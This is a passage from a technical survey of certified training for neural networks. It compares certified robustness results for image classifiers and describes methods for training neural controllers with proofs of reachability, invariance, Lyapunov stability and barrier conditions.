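| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

Natural accuracy improved on every benchmark, and certified accuracy improved by more than the variation between runs on all of them except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The teacher did not have to be verifiable. At 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images on the teacher and 64.4% on the student. Teachers trained only on unaltered images gave worse results.

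*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which makes the student imitate the teacher's answers. Its loss is

(1 − α) · D + α · L_IBP,

where D measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original image. Reducing D amounts to training on attacked images with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, the loss always falls further if the correct class increases its lead. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 90% and another 9%, the ideal lead is log 10, or about 2.3. This may make the loss smoother, though the paper offers that only as a possible explanation.

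In the paper's main results, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. Its natural accuracies of 79.21%, 53.69% and 40.06% were all lower than CC-Dist's, so the two methods make different trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. When both methods used the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.80%. But those settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's own paper reports a certified accuracy almost five points higher for CC-Dist, so most of the gap probably reflects the settings.

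### The best figures so far

These appear to be the highest certified accuracies published for ReLU networks by late 2026:

| Data and perturbation | Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
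| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75 | 30.67 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 14.12 |

The figure for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 comes from AD-CERT's comparison with CC-Dist and is slightly higher than that paper's main result. On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP beats AD-CERT by 0.02 points, or two images. Neither distillation paper includes the tuned MTL-IBP result on TinyImageNet, which is higher than either paper's own result.

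At 8/255, SortNet, a different kind of network, does better, certifying 40.39% of the images with a natural accuracy of 54.84%. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than ε when each pixel changes by at most ε. If the winning class leads every other by more than 2ε, no permitted change can alter the answer, so one run of the network is enough for a proof. But SortNet is far behind at 2/255, with 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet, with 18.18%. More training data may help such designs. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that adding artificially generated images raised certified accuracy by up to eight points in some cases.

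### What is certified, and what to call it

AD-CERT's main result at 2/255 is a certified accuracy of 65.08%, which means that 6,508 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have a proof of robustness. The network classifies 7,921 of the unaltered images correctly and the other 2,079 incorrectly. For 1,082 of the correctly classified images, an attack found a permitted change that leads to a wrong answer, so the network is known to violate the robustness property around more than a tenth of the test images. Neither the attack nor the verifier settled the remaining 331.

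A new image has no certificate until a verifier has checked it. The test result estimates how often that check would succeed on similar images, but not which ones would pass. The check also proves less for a new image than for a test image, because the new image's correct class is unknown. The verifier can prove that the network's answer stays the same under every permitted change, but not that the answer is correct.

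A developer could still make a program act only on answers that a verifier has proved stable. The paper on CC-Dist acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to do this in real time. The methods rank differently under a fast check. Kaulen and colleagues, using CROWN alone at 2/255, certified 53.21% of the test images on an IBP network and 50.09% on an MTL-IBP network, both trained with previously published settings. They argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than extend time limits to certify a few more images.

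Lin and colleagues used "correct by construction" for a procedure that returns a network only when it has a proof. The classifiers in this section do not meet that standard and are better described as "trained to be verifiable". Their training ends after a fixed number of passes through the data, without a proof for any test image. The verifier later finds that the property holds for some images and not for others.

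SortNet comes closer to being correct by construction, and the paper on AD-CERT describes such designs as "robustness by construction". The limit on how fast SortNet's scores can change holds by construction for every input. Whether the correct class has a large enough lead still depends on training, and at 8/255 it does for only two images in five. The subtitle of *Lipschitz Thinking* calls these networks "certifiable-by-design", which is more exact.

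## Controllers trained on reachable sets over many time steps

When a network steers a vehicle, a verifier can enclose the vehicle's possible states at each time step, computing each enclosure from the previous one. Li and colleagues call this sequence of sets a forward reachable tube.

The enclosures can grow even when the true sets do not. One example is a system with two state variables in which each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by a factor c, which depends on the controller. At the start, both variables lie between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2·c times as long as the original square's. The next step starts from that whole box, including corners that the system cannot reach, and multiplies the sides by √2·c again. With c = 1, the box is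 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set has rotated back to the original square.

A verifier can avoid this error by treating all eight steps as one deep network and substituting backwards to the starting square. Every step in the example is linear, so the result is exact. With nonlinear motion, relaxation errors still build up from step to step, and CROWN's running time grows roughly with the square of the depth.

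The controller affects the error too. The state approaches the origin with both c = 0.8 and c = 0.6, but the boxes grow by 13% per step with c = 0.8 and shrink by 15% per step with c = 0.6. Box-by-box bounds can therefore prove convergence only for c = 0.6. Training on the bounds can steer the weights towards controllers whose boxes shrink.

### Reach-avoid and invariance

In *Design-while-Verify*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) define a reach-avoid property as requiring that, within a time limit T, the system enters a goal region at some point and never enters an unsafe region. A verifier can prove this with enclosures by showing that every enclosure misses the unsafe region and at least one lies entirely inside the goal. If an enclosure only partly overlaps the goal, the system may miss the goal from some starting states.

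A set is invariant if the system never leaves it after entering. A verifier can prove this by showing that the enclosure of the next states lies inside the set. If the controller's action depends only on the current state, the same argument applies at every later step, so the proof covers all future time. In the example, the starting square is invariant with c = 0.6 but not with c = 0.8, which moves the corner (1, 1) outside the square, to a point 1.13 from the origin along one axis.

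### Reachable sets in the loss

Chaudhury and colleagues train a controller entirely on its reachable sets, without rewards from simulated runs. In each training iteration, CROWN computes a box for every time step, starting each calculation from the previous box. The loss depends on the boxes, and its gradient passes back through all the steps to the controller's weights. After each update, the program checks whether the boxes satisfy the specification. The loss is a weighted sum of terms such as these:

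- **Goal distance:** the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal, added up over all steps.
- **Overlap:** the volume that each box shares with the goal, which training should increase, or with an obstacle, which it should reduce.
- **Volume:** the total volume of the boxes.
- **Invariance:** how far the upper and lower corners of the box move from one step to the next, counted from a chosen step onwards.

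The loss for reaching the goal needs both a distance term and an overlap term. While a box lies entirely outside the goal, the overlap is zero and has no gradient, so only the distance term can move the box closer.

The first test used a unicycle model, a simple vehicle whose controller sets its speed and turning rate. The vehicle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each coordinate and in its heading, and has to reach a goal around (7, 7) without hitting two obstacles. One controller was affine, meaning each action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Its simulated paths avoided the obstacles, but the boxes bounding its reachable states overlapped one, so there was no proof that it was safe. The other controller was a ReLU network with three hidden layers and about 1,200 weights. It reached the goal in 24 steps, and all its boxes stayed clear of the obstacles.

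CROWN handles an affine controller exactly, so the looseness in that case must have come from the laws of motion, which multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading, and from enclosing the possible states in a new box at every step. The network adds relaxation errors of its own, but its greater flexibility in setting the path and keeping the possible states close together apparently outweighed them.

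The model moves the vehicle in jumps of about 0.4 units on average, and the proof covers only the positions at the 24 steps. The vehicle could in principle pass through the corner of an obstacle between two steps.

The volume term reduces the computation such proofs need. In the comparison described earlier, a higher weight on this term tightened CROWN's bounds and hardly changed the vehicle's behaviour. To get a similar result for the controller with the looser bounds, a verifier would have to split the starting set or bound many steps together. The extra computation matters for a vehicle that recomputes its reachable sets when the goal or the obstacles change while it is driving.

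In another test, the unicycle drove for 40 steps, with the invariance term active from step 22. CROWN's box for step 23 lay inside its box for step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step 22 box. That box contains no obstacles, so the vehicle is safe from then on. But the box is 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal is a square with sides of 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside the goal.

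The largest test used a drone model with three position variables and three velocity variables, which includes air resistance but not tilting or rotors. The drone starts anywhere in a cube with sides of 1, with a velocity of up to 0.5 in each direction, and flies towards the point (3, 3, 3) past two spherical obstacles. None of the boxes touched an obstacle in 20 steps, which proves the avoidance part of the property. The evidence for the reaching part comes from sampled flights, which Chaudhury and colleagues report moved towards the goal.

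Unlike Lin and colleagues' loss for collision avoidance, the loss in these tests cannot serve as a proof. It ended at 1,293 in the invariance test and at 2,382 for the drone. It cannot approach zero because the distance term counts every step, including early ones far from the goal. Some terms also conflict. One of the drone's obstacles has a radius of 0.3 and is centred 1 unit from the goal. A further penalty applies to any box within 1 unit of the obstacle's surface, so the drone cannot reach the goal without incurring it.

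Training therefore compromises between the terms, which is why Chaudhury and colleagues warn that the controller may still violate its specification. If the separate check succeeds, it proves that the controller meets the specification, whatever the value of the loss. For cases where the check fails, they suggest bounding several steps at a time or training different controllers for different parts of the starting set.

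### Gradients from repeated verification

Wang and colleagues had trained controllers on reachable sets three years earlier, with verifiers that provide no gradients. Their method changes the controller's weights θ by a small amount p in both directions, runs the verifier on both versions, and estimates the slope as

(d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.

For the unsafe region, d is the distance to the reachable set if the two don't overlap, and minus the size of the overlap if they do. The signs are reversed for the goal, so training tries to increase both values of d. In a second version, d measures how far the points of the final reachable set would have to move to be spread evenly over the goal or the unsafe region.

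Training stops when the reachable set avoids the unsafe region and touches the goal, or when the iterations run out. Touching the goal is not enough, so the program then divides the starting set into pieces and keeps those whose reachable set lies entirely inside the goal at some moment. If training stopped because the check succeeded, the controller comes with a proof for these pieces and is correct by construction there. The method may fail to find a controller even if one exists.

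The tests covered a cruise control system, the Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear system with two variables) and a system with three variables. Each range in the table covers the averages for the two versions of d.

| System and controller | Verifier | Iterations | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, linear | Flow* | 62–64 | 6 s |
| Oscillator, network | ReachNN | 9–11 | 516 s |
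| Oscillator, network | POLAR | 9–12 | 72 s |
| Three variables, network | ReachNN | 6–7 | 195 s |
| Three variables, network | POLAR | 18–42 | 23 s |

Verification succeeded for every row of the table. Wang and colleagues also trained six controllers with two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards in simulation. The verifiers proved one of the six, found three unsafe and could not reach a result for the other two.

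The proofs cover continuous time, including the motion between control actions, but the starting sets are tiny. The oscillator's starting set is a square with sides of 0.02, and with one version of d the program could certify only 60% of it.

On the oscillator, tighter bounds from more precise ReachNN settings cut training from about 9 iterations to about 7. But each iteration took 780 seconds instead of 516, so total training time rose from about 77 minutes to about 91.

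Like PGPE for image classifiers, estimating gradients by differences works with any verifier, but each pair of runs measures the slope in only one direction. Computing the full gradient for the unicycle network by changing each weight separately would take more than 2,300 verifier runs. With CROWN's bounds, one backward pass gives the full gradient.

When Chaudhury and colleagues trained controllers for the Van der Pol oscillator, the difference method took 188 seconds and CROWN gradients took 45. Their set-up must have differed from the original one, in which 188 seconds would have been enough for only two or three iterations with the faster verifier. On the unicycle, the difference method did not perform well with either kind of controller. They also used a slightly different loss for the difference method, so the gradients may not explain the whole gap.

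### Longer horizons

Bounds over many steps are loosest at the start of training, when the controller has not yet learned to keep the states close together. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) therefore lengthens the horizon gradually. It starts with a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and trains it to be provably safe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on up to step K. A ReLU network models the system's dynamics, so k steps of the system form one deep network that α,β-CROWN can bound as a whole.

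The method divides the starting set into cells and bounds where each cell can be after k steps. Suppose an obstacle covers the positions from a to b, and the verifier places the vehicle between l and u. The penalty is then

max(0, u − a) · max(0, b − l).

For an obstacle from 2 to 3 and a vehicle between 1.5 and 2.4, the penalty is (2.4 − 2) × (3 − 1.5) = 0.6. It falls to zero once the vehicle's upper bound u is at most 2, so a zero proves that the vehicle misses the obstacle at that step. Training minimises this penalty along with the usual reinforcement learning loss, which rewards the controller for reaching its goal quickly.

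Training the controller to be safe at step 20 could make it unsafe at step 10. The program therefore records cells that came close to the unsafe region in earlier phases and includes them in all later training. This takes a lot of computation because each recorded step needs its own deep network. Wu and colleagues therefore group neighbouring steps together.

If a controller still fails for some cells, the program keeps it for the cells where the proof succeeded and trains another for the rest. The system then uses the controller assigned to the cell it starts in. This is much easier than finding a single controller that works for every starting state, and each new controller can only add to the proved region.

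Wu and colleagues tested the method on lane following, on obstacle avoidance for a car, and on three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. They proved safety over horizons up to ten times as long as those of five earlier methods. In simulation, the controllers also had no safety violations over entire episodes, which lasted far longer than the proved horizon. The proof ends at step K. Wu and colleagues accept this limit because invariance, which would guarantee safety for all future time, has been very hard to prove except for the simplest systems.

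The shape of the enclosure also limits the horizon. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, by Shen and Chou (2026), replaces boxes with Taylor models, which describe a set by a formula plus a small interval for the error:

c + Az + I.

Here z is the starting state and the time, c and A are fixed numbers, and I is the interval. In the rotation example, A would record each turn exactly, so the enclosure would not grow with c = 1. The method, DiffReach, handles the motion in continuous time. To find a valid I, it guesses an interval and passes it once through the equations of motion. If the result lies inside the guess, the enclosure is sound. Otherwise it tries a larger interval. CROWN supplies linear bounds for the neural networks, and these bounds fit into the same formula.

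All these calculations run on a graphics processor and have gradients. Shen and Chou add a penalty on the size of the reachable sets to the ordinary training loss. Like Wu and colleagues, they lengthen the horizon as training proceeds. They train controllers this way, and also models of the system's motion, because a model that amplifies small errors makes every later enclosure larger.

Their planner also uses the sets while the robot is working. It compares many possible sequences of actions by their reachable sets and by how well they meet the planning objective, and improves them by gradient descent. Shen and Chou used it to push a T-shaped block, in simulation and with a real robot, and to fly a simulated quadrotor. They also tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions, compared with six for the earlier drone model. The enclosures are sound for the plan being considered, provided the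 error in the current state stays within an assumed limit. Unlike the proofs of Wu and colleagues, they do not certify a controller in advance for a whole region of starting states.

### Working backwards from the goal

One can also compute the sets before training the network. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) start with a planned path to the goal and work backwards along it. For each step, they compute a set of states from which some permitted action leads into the next set despite any disturbance within given limits. Any approximation error must make these sets too small rather than too large, because every state in them must have such an action. Like the sets in Koller and colleagues' training method, they are zonotopes.

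The sets guarantee that a suitable action exists, and the network must learn to choose it. For each step, Xu and colleagues draw 100 states from the current set, many of them near its edge, and use 70 for training and 30 for validation. The loss measures how far the next state is from the centre of the next set, scaled so that values up to 1 mean the state is inside the set. Values above 1 get an extra penalty. The network's structure ensures that it gives exactly the planned action whenever the vehicle is on the planned path.

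For a simple car model with three obstacles, training took seven to nine minutes for each of three planned paths. In 1,000 simulated drives per path, with random disturbances up to three times the model's stated limits, the car always reached the goal safely. All the drives still succeeded when the starting set for one path was scaled up by 10%, 20% or 30%.

This is strong evidence but not a proof in the sense used so far, because the network learned from a finite number of points. Xu and colleagues instead give a statistical guarantee, using a method called conformal prediction. None of the 1,000 test drives had a violation, so a new drive from the same random process has at least a 99.9% chance of having none either. The guarantee does not cover disturbances chosen to cause the most harm.

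Xu and colleagues argue that formal reachability analysis is impractical for long paths, but their own sets might make it practical. A verifier could check each step separately by proving that the network sends every state in one set into the next. Together, these checks would prove the whole reach-avoid property. The car has only three state variables, and errors would not build up along the path because each check would start from a set computed in advance.

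### Training on a finite set of states

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the state, instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, so the tool can find that action by running the network once and doesn't need to bound its outputs.

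The tool then works out which boxes the system can enter next. In one example, a car in a valley has a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02, and the network chooses an action of 0.001. The next velocity is

v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p),

where p is the position and v the current velocity. It lies between −0.0015 and about 0.019, and the next position between 0 and 0.22. (The paper prints a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not match its formula.) Trainify draws an arrow from the current box to every box that overlaps these ranges. Doing this for all reachable boxes produces a finite map of the system's possible behaviour.

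A model checker, a program that examines all paths through such a map, can prove properties that have no time limit, such as that the car always reaches the hilltop eventually. If a proof fails, Trainify halves the boxes where the property breaks, along the variables that appear in the property, and resumes training on the finer division. Some of these failures are false alarms caused by the overestimated ranges, but Trainify does not distinguish them from real violations. It repeats this until it has proved every property.

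Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright. They checked nine properties, of which six concern safety and three require the system to reach a target. Some problems used two sizes of network, which brought the total to 16 cases, and Trainify proved all of them. For networks from ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved eight cases, could not decide two, and does not support the properties in the other six. Simulations found violations in three of the eight unproved cases. Both kinds of training gave about the same average rewards.

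Trainify's verification time depends little on the size of the network, as these average times show:

| Property | Hidden layers | Trainify | Ordinary training, Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s |
| Car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| Cart on a spring (Tora) stays in range | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| Cart on a spring (Tora) stays in range | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |
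| System B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89 s | 5 s |
| System B1 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 66 s | 28 s |

Trainify computes the ranges for the next state with SciPy, a general library for numerical computing. A numerical optimiser can miss the true maximum, and Trainify could then leave out an arrow that belongs on the map. The proofs are sound only if this never happens, whereas CROWN's bounds hold without any search for a maximum.

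The number of boxes also limits the method to small systems. With 20 intervals per variable, the car in the valley needs 400 boxes, a system with four variables needs 160,000, and the drone model with six variables would need 64 million. Splitting boxes only where a proof fails reduces these numbers, but Jin and colleagues say that systems with many variables will need other ways of grouping states.

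## Controllers trained together with a proof of stability

A condition on a single time step can prove that a controller works for all time, which avoids chaining reachable sets and the errors that build up in them. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that plays the role of energy. V is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, and it has to fall at every step:

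V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x_t),

where κ is a small positive constant. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. It therefore tends to zero, and the state tends to the goal.

In the rotating system of the previous section, box-by-box bounds could not prove convergence for c = 0.8, even though each step brings the state 20% closer to the origin. Let V be the squared distance from the origin. Rotation does not change this distance, so each step multiplies V by 0.8² = 0.64, and the condition holds with κ = 0.36. The verifier only has to prove this for one step from every state in the region of interest.

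### The region of attraction

Few controllers can bring a system to its goal from every state, because motors have limited force. The states from which the system converges to the goal form its region of attraction. A proof usually covers only part of this region, and the aim of training is to make that part large.

The proved region must be invariant, since a step could otherwise carry the system to a state where V might rise. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) choose a box B around the goal and a threshold ρ, and define the region S as all states in B where V is below ρ. For every state in S, they require that V falls as above and that the next state lies in B. S is then invariant, because V is still below ρ at the next state, which is therefore also in S.

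Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but the shape of S depends on V. Yang and colleagues therefore define the condition over the whole box B, where every state must either have V ≥ ρ or meet both requirements.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B, then took the largest region of the form V < ρ that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues compare the two conditions on a system of two variables between −1 and 1, where each step shrinks both by 10% and V is again the squared distance. Their condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4, while the older one certifies only the disc inside it, with an area of 3.14. The older condition was too strict to use for a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, because attacks always found states in B where V rose.

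### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues train the controller and V together. In each round, a gradient-based attack searches B for states that violate the condition, and training adjusts the weights to remove all the violations collected so far. Another loss term pulls chosen states into S so that the region grows, and a penalty on large weights makes the networks easier to verify. B starts small and expands during training. Earlier work called a slow exact solver in every round. Yang and colleagues run α,β-CROWN only after training, both to verify the condition and to search for the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

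This method produced the first certified neural controllers that do not observe the full state. In one test, a quadrotor receives only distances from a lidar sensor. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from these distances, so the proof must cover the estimation errors as well as the true state, eight variables in all. The proof took 8.9 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with six variables that the controller observes directly, and 33 seconds for a pendulum.

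Training can remove every violation an attack finds and still leave a network that is slow to verify. Suppose a single variable follows x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1u_t with the controller u = −kx, and let V = x² and κ = 0.1. Each step multiplies V by 0.81 when k = 1 and by about 0.899 when k = 0.52. Both are below the limit of 1 − κ = 0.9, so neither controller has a counterexample, and a loss that measures violations at individual states is zero for both.

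For k = 1, the verifier has to prove that 0.81x² − 0.9x² is never positive. If it bounds the two terms separately, it can replace x² with a straight line above the curve in the first term and a tangent below it in the second. These lines are accurate only on short intervals. With the tangent at the midpoint, the verifier can prove the condition on an interval from l to u if u is at most 1.63 times l. For k = 0.52, where V falls only just fast enough, u can be at most 1.08 times l. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 therefore takes 10 intervals for the first controller and 63 for the second. If a system with six variables needed pieces six times narrower in every direction, it would need 6⁶, or about 47,000, times as many pieces.

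The example also shows why verification is hardest near the goal. The intervals have to shrink in proportion to x, and this method cannot verify any interval that touches 0, however short.

### How CT-BaB trains on the bound

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, put the verifier's bound into the loss instead. Their method, CT-BaB, starts from a function that measures how far a state x violates Yang and colleagues' condition:

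g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + H(x⁺)}.

Here x⁺ is the next state, and H(x⁺) adds up how far each of its variables lies outside B. If V(x) is at least ρ, the first term is zero or negative and so is g, because the condition applies only to states inside the region. Otherwise g is zero only if V falls fast enough and the next state stays in B.

CROWN can compute an upper bound on g over any box of states, but over the whole of B this bound would be far too loose. CT-BaB therefore keeps a data set of smaller boxes that cover B without overlapping, and trains on them as an image classifier trains on images. For each box, the loss contains

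max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ · max(0, g(x′) + ε),

where ḡ is the upper bound on g over the box, x′ is the worst state that an attack finds in it, and ε is a small safety margin. If ḡ is at most zero for every box, the condition holds throughout B.

The attack term quickly leads training to a controller with few real violations, so the bound term then serves mainly to make that controller provable. The attack term also helps with boxes whose bounds are still too loose at the end of training, because a verifier that splits them further may still succeed if they contain no real violations. In the settings Shi and colleagues list, λ is only 0.0001.

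Training begins with a uniform grid of about as many boxes as fit in one batch. After each epoch, CT-BaB halves every box whose bound is still positive. It tries a split along each dimension and keeps the one whose two halves have the lowest total loss. ART, the method for collision avoidance, instead estimates the benefit of a split from the gradient. A box proved in one epoch can fail in a later one because the weights have changed, and CT-BaB then splits it too. Most splits happen where at least one variable is close to its value at the goal.

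Without an extra term in the loss, training could make the loss small by making V large. If V were at least ρ almost everywhere, g would be at most zero there, but the certified region would be almost empty. CT-BaB therefore draws random states from B and measures the share with V below ρ. If that share is under a chosen target, the extra term penalises the states where V is too high.

CT-BaB starts from random weights, whereas Yang and colleagues' method and its predecessors usually needed a working controller from classical linear control theory. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the condition over all of B, splitting the unproved boxes until it has proved the condition on each one. In the revised version of the method, α,β-CROWN can start with the boxes that training produced.

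### Results against counterexample training

For the quadrotor whose full state is known, CT-BaB reduced verification time from Yang and colleagues' 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and certified a region 16 times larger. With lidar measurements, verification time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger. These ratios compare volumes in six and eight dimensions, so the regions are on average about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

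Much of the time that CT-BaB saves in verification goes into longer training. For the quadrotor with a known state, training and verification together took 1.24 hours with counterexample training and 1.51 hours with CT-BaB. With lidar, α,β-CROWN finished in 0.8 hours when it started from the boxes produced in training, but was still running after 12 hours when it started from the whole of B. The network was therefore not quick to verify without those boxes, although the verifier also had more to prove because the network's region was much larger.

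An earlier version of the paper covers the smaller systems in more detail. The table shows verification times and the size of the certified region in the units of each system's state.

| System | Counterexamples: time | Region | CT-BaB: time | Region | CT-BaB training | Boxes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, high torque | 33 s | 239.0 | 32 s | 495.4 | 6 min | 69,000 |
| Pendulum, low torque | 25 s | 187.2 | 26 s | 275.0 | 32 min | 657,000 |
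| Path tracking, high torque | 39 s | 18.3 | 31 s | 21.6 | 17 min | 7.6 million |
| Path tracking, low torque | 34 s | 10.5 | 27 s | 11.5 | 16 min | 223,000 |
| 2D quadrotor | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 11.5 min | 54.4 | 107 min | 34 million |

The pendulum and the path-following vehicle have two state variables each, and most of their verification time goes into starting α,β-CROWN. The gain for these systems is a larger certified region, which grew from 41% to 86% of the box for the pendulum with high torque. The quadrotor took 11.5 minutes to verify in this version, which accounts for the fivefold speed-up mentioned earlier, from the tutorial on α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues.

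By the end of training, CROWN's bounds alone proved every box for both pendulums, which completed the proof for those two systems. For the quadrotor they proved 88% of the boxes, and α,β-CROWN was needed for the rest. The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, so the difficulty comes mainly from the number of state variables and the laws of motion.

Shi and colleagues also trained the quadrotor controller without splitting boxes during training. This run used 65 million boxes, almost twice as many as the full method ended with, and CROWN proved 99.95% of them. But nearly all of those boxes lay outside the region, where there is nothing to prove, and CROWN proved only 38% of the boxes that might overlap it. α,β-CROWN could not complete the proof, and even if it had, the region's volume would have been only 0.08. The share of proved boxes is therefore a poor measure of success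 without the size of the region. A run that split boxes during training by a simpler rule also failed.

Later repeats suggest that CT-BaB is less reliable than these single results imply. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran CT-BaB and counterexample training five times each on six systems with two variables. CT-BaB produced a verified controller in 21 of its 30 runs, and counterexample training did so in 25. Counterexample training also gave a larger average region for path tracking with high torque, 24.1 compared with 15.3. For the quadrotor, CT-BaB's region averaged 44.5 and counterexample training's averaged 2.3, which is close to the original ratio, although these repeats relied on attacks instead of proofs.

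The quadrotor result has another limit. The earlier version lists κ = 0 for this system, following Yang and colleagues, and κ = 0.001 for the smaller ones. With κ = 0, the condition proves that the drone never leaves the region, but it allows V to stay constant, so it does not by itself prove that the drone converges to the goal.

A positive κ also allows for disturbances. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues let a disturbance raise V by up to ν at each step. If V is at most ρ before a step, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν afterwards. This is no more than ρ if ν ≤ κρ, so with κ = 0 the argument works only when ν = 0.

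### Larger systems and continuous time

The two-stage method of Li and colleagues has reached systems with up to 12 variables, though with weaker evidence as the number of variables grows. It treats motion in continuous time, where V has to fall at every instant:

∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

Here f(x) is the velocity of the state, and ∇V(x) is the gradient of V. α,β-CROWN has to bound their product. Products are hard to bound tightly with linear functions, so this condition is harder to verify than the one for discrete time steps.

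The method's main idea is to choose training data using the current values of V. By a theorem of Zubov, a function that satisfies a stricter condition than a Lyapunov function must approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. Li and colleagues train V towards such a function, so they can use its values to pick some states inside the estimated region and others outside it. They also enlarge the training box to contain the paths of simulated runs that reach the goal, so a badly chosen box does not limit the region. The second stage removes violations with counterexamples, much as Yang and colleagues do.

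In the four-variable problem of balancing a pole on a cart, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so random sampling would rarely hit it. All five runs produced a proved controller, with an average region size of 306. CT-BaB succeeded in one of five runs, with a region size of 0.93. However, the proof is slow, and one verification took 21 hours.

For the 2D quadrotor, which has six variables, Li and colleagues could no longer prove the full condition. α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that the drone never leaves a smaller region, V ≤ 0.2. The larger region they report has about 150,000 times the volume of CT-BaB's, but they tested it with attacks rather than proving it. For a 3D quadrotor with 12 variables, longer attacks often still found states where V rises. Their evidence that this controller works is more than a million simulated flights, all of which converged.

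Successful simulations are much easier to obtain than a valid Lyapunov function. On the cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor, all simulated runs converged after the first stage of training, yet attacks still found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every case. The second stage removed the violations the attacks could find, which was enough for a proof on the cart-pole.

Li and colleagues also handle the neighbourhood of the goal more carefully than Yang and colleagues, who left a small box around the goal out of the check and so did not prove what happens inside it. Li and colleagues leave out a small region of the form V ≤ c₁ and prove that V falls everywhere between this region and the outer edge, V = c₂. They also check that no path leaves through the side of the training box. Every path that starts in the outer region therefore enters the small one in finite time and stays there. They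 do not prove that the path reaches the exact goal, but for a small enough c₁ the difference hardly matters in practice.

### Barrier functions

Some controllers only have to keep a system safe, not bring it to a particular state. A barrier function B, like the barrier certificates described earlier, is enough for these controllers. B has to decrease only on the boundary where it is zero, so the condition is weaker than Lyapunov's.

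*Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees* (Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues, 2020) describes an early verification-in-the-loop algorithm of this kind. The developer supplies B, and the algorithm searches for a controller that satisfies it. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss measured in simulations, which includes a large penalty for violating the barrier condition. The solver dReal then checks the condition on the whole boundary. If the check fails, dReal returns a tiny box that may contain a violation, and the algorithm adds its centre to the starting states for the next round. The loss is the highest value over all these states, so a controller that fixes a new violation but brings back an old one still scores badly.

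The algorithm can succeed only if B suits the system. Deshmukh and colleagues give an example with two variables where the boundary is the unit circle and the control affects only the first variable. At the point (0, 1), B rises at a rate of 2 whatever the controller does, so training cannot help.

Later work learns the barrier function too. In *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang trains a network as the barrier and checks it with linear bounds on its output and gradient, splitting the state space wherever the bounds are too loose. Training then draws more data from the pieces that remain unproved. The bounds therefore determine where to train, while CT-BaB also reduces the bounds themselves, as does the zonotope method for barrier certificates described earlier. On a pendulum, Wang's approach certified a larger safe set than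 earlier neural barrier functions. Wang also used a learned barrier to keep a controller safe in a two-dimensional navigation task.

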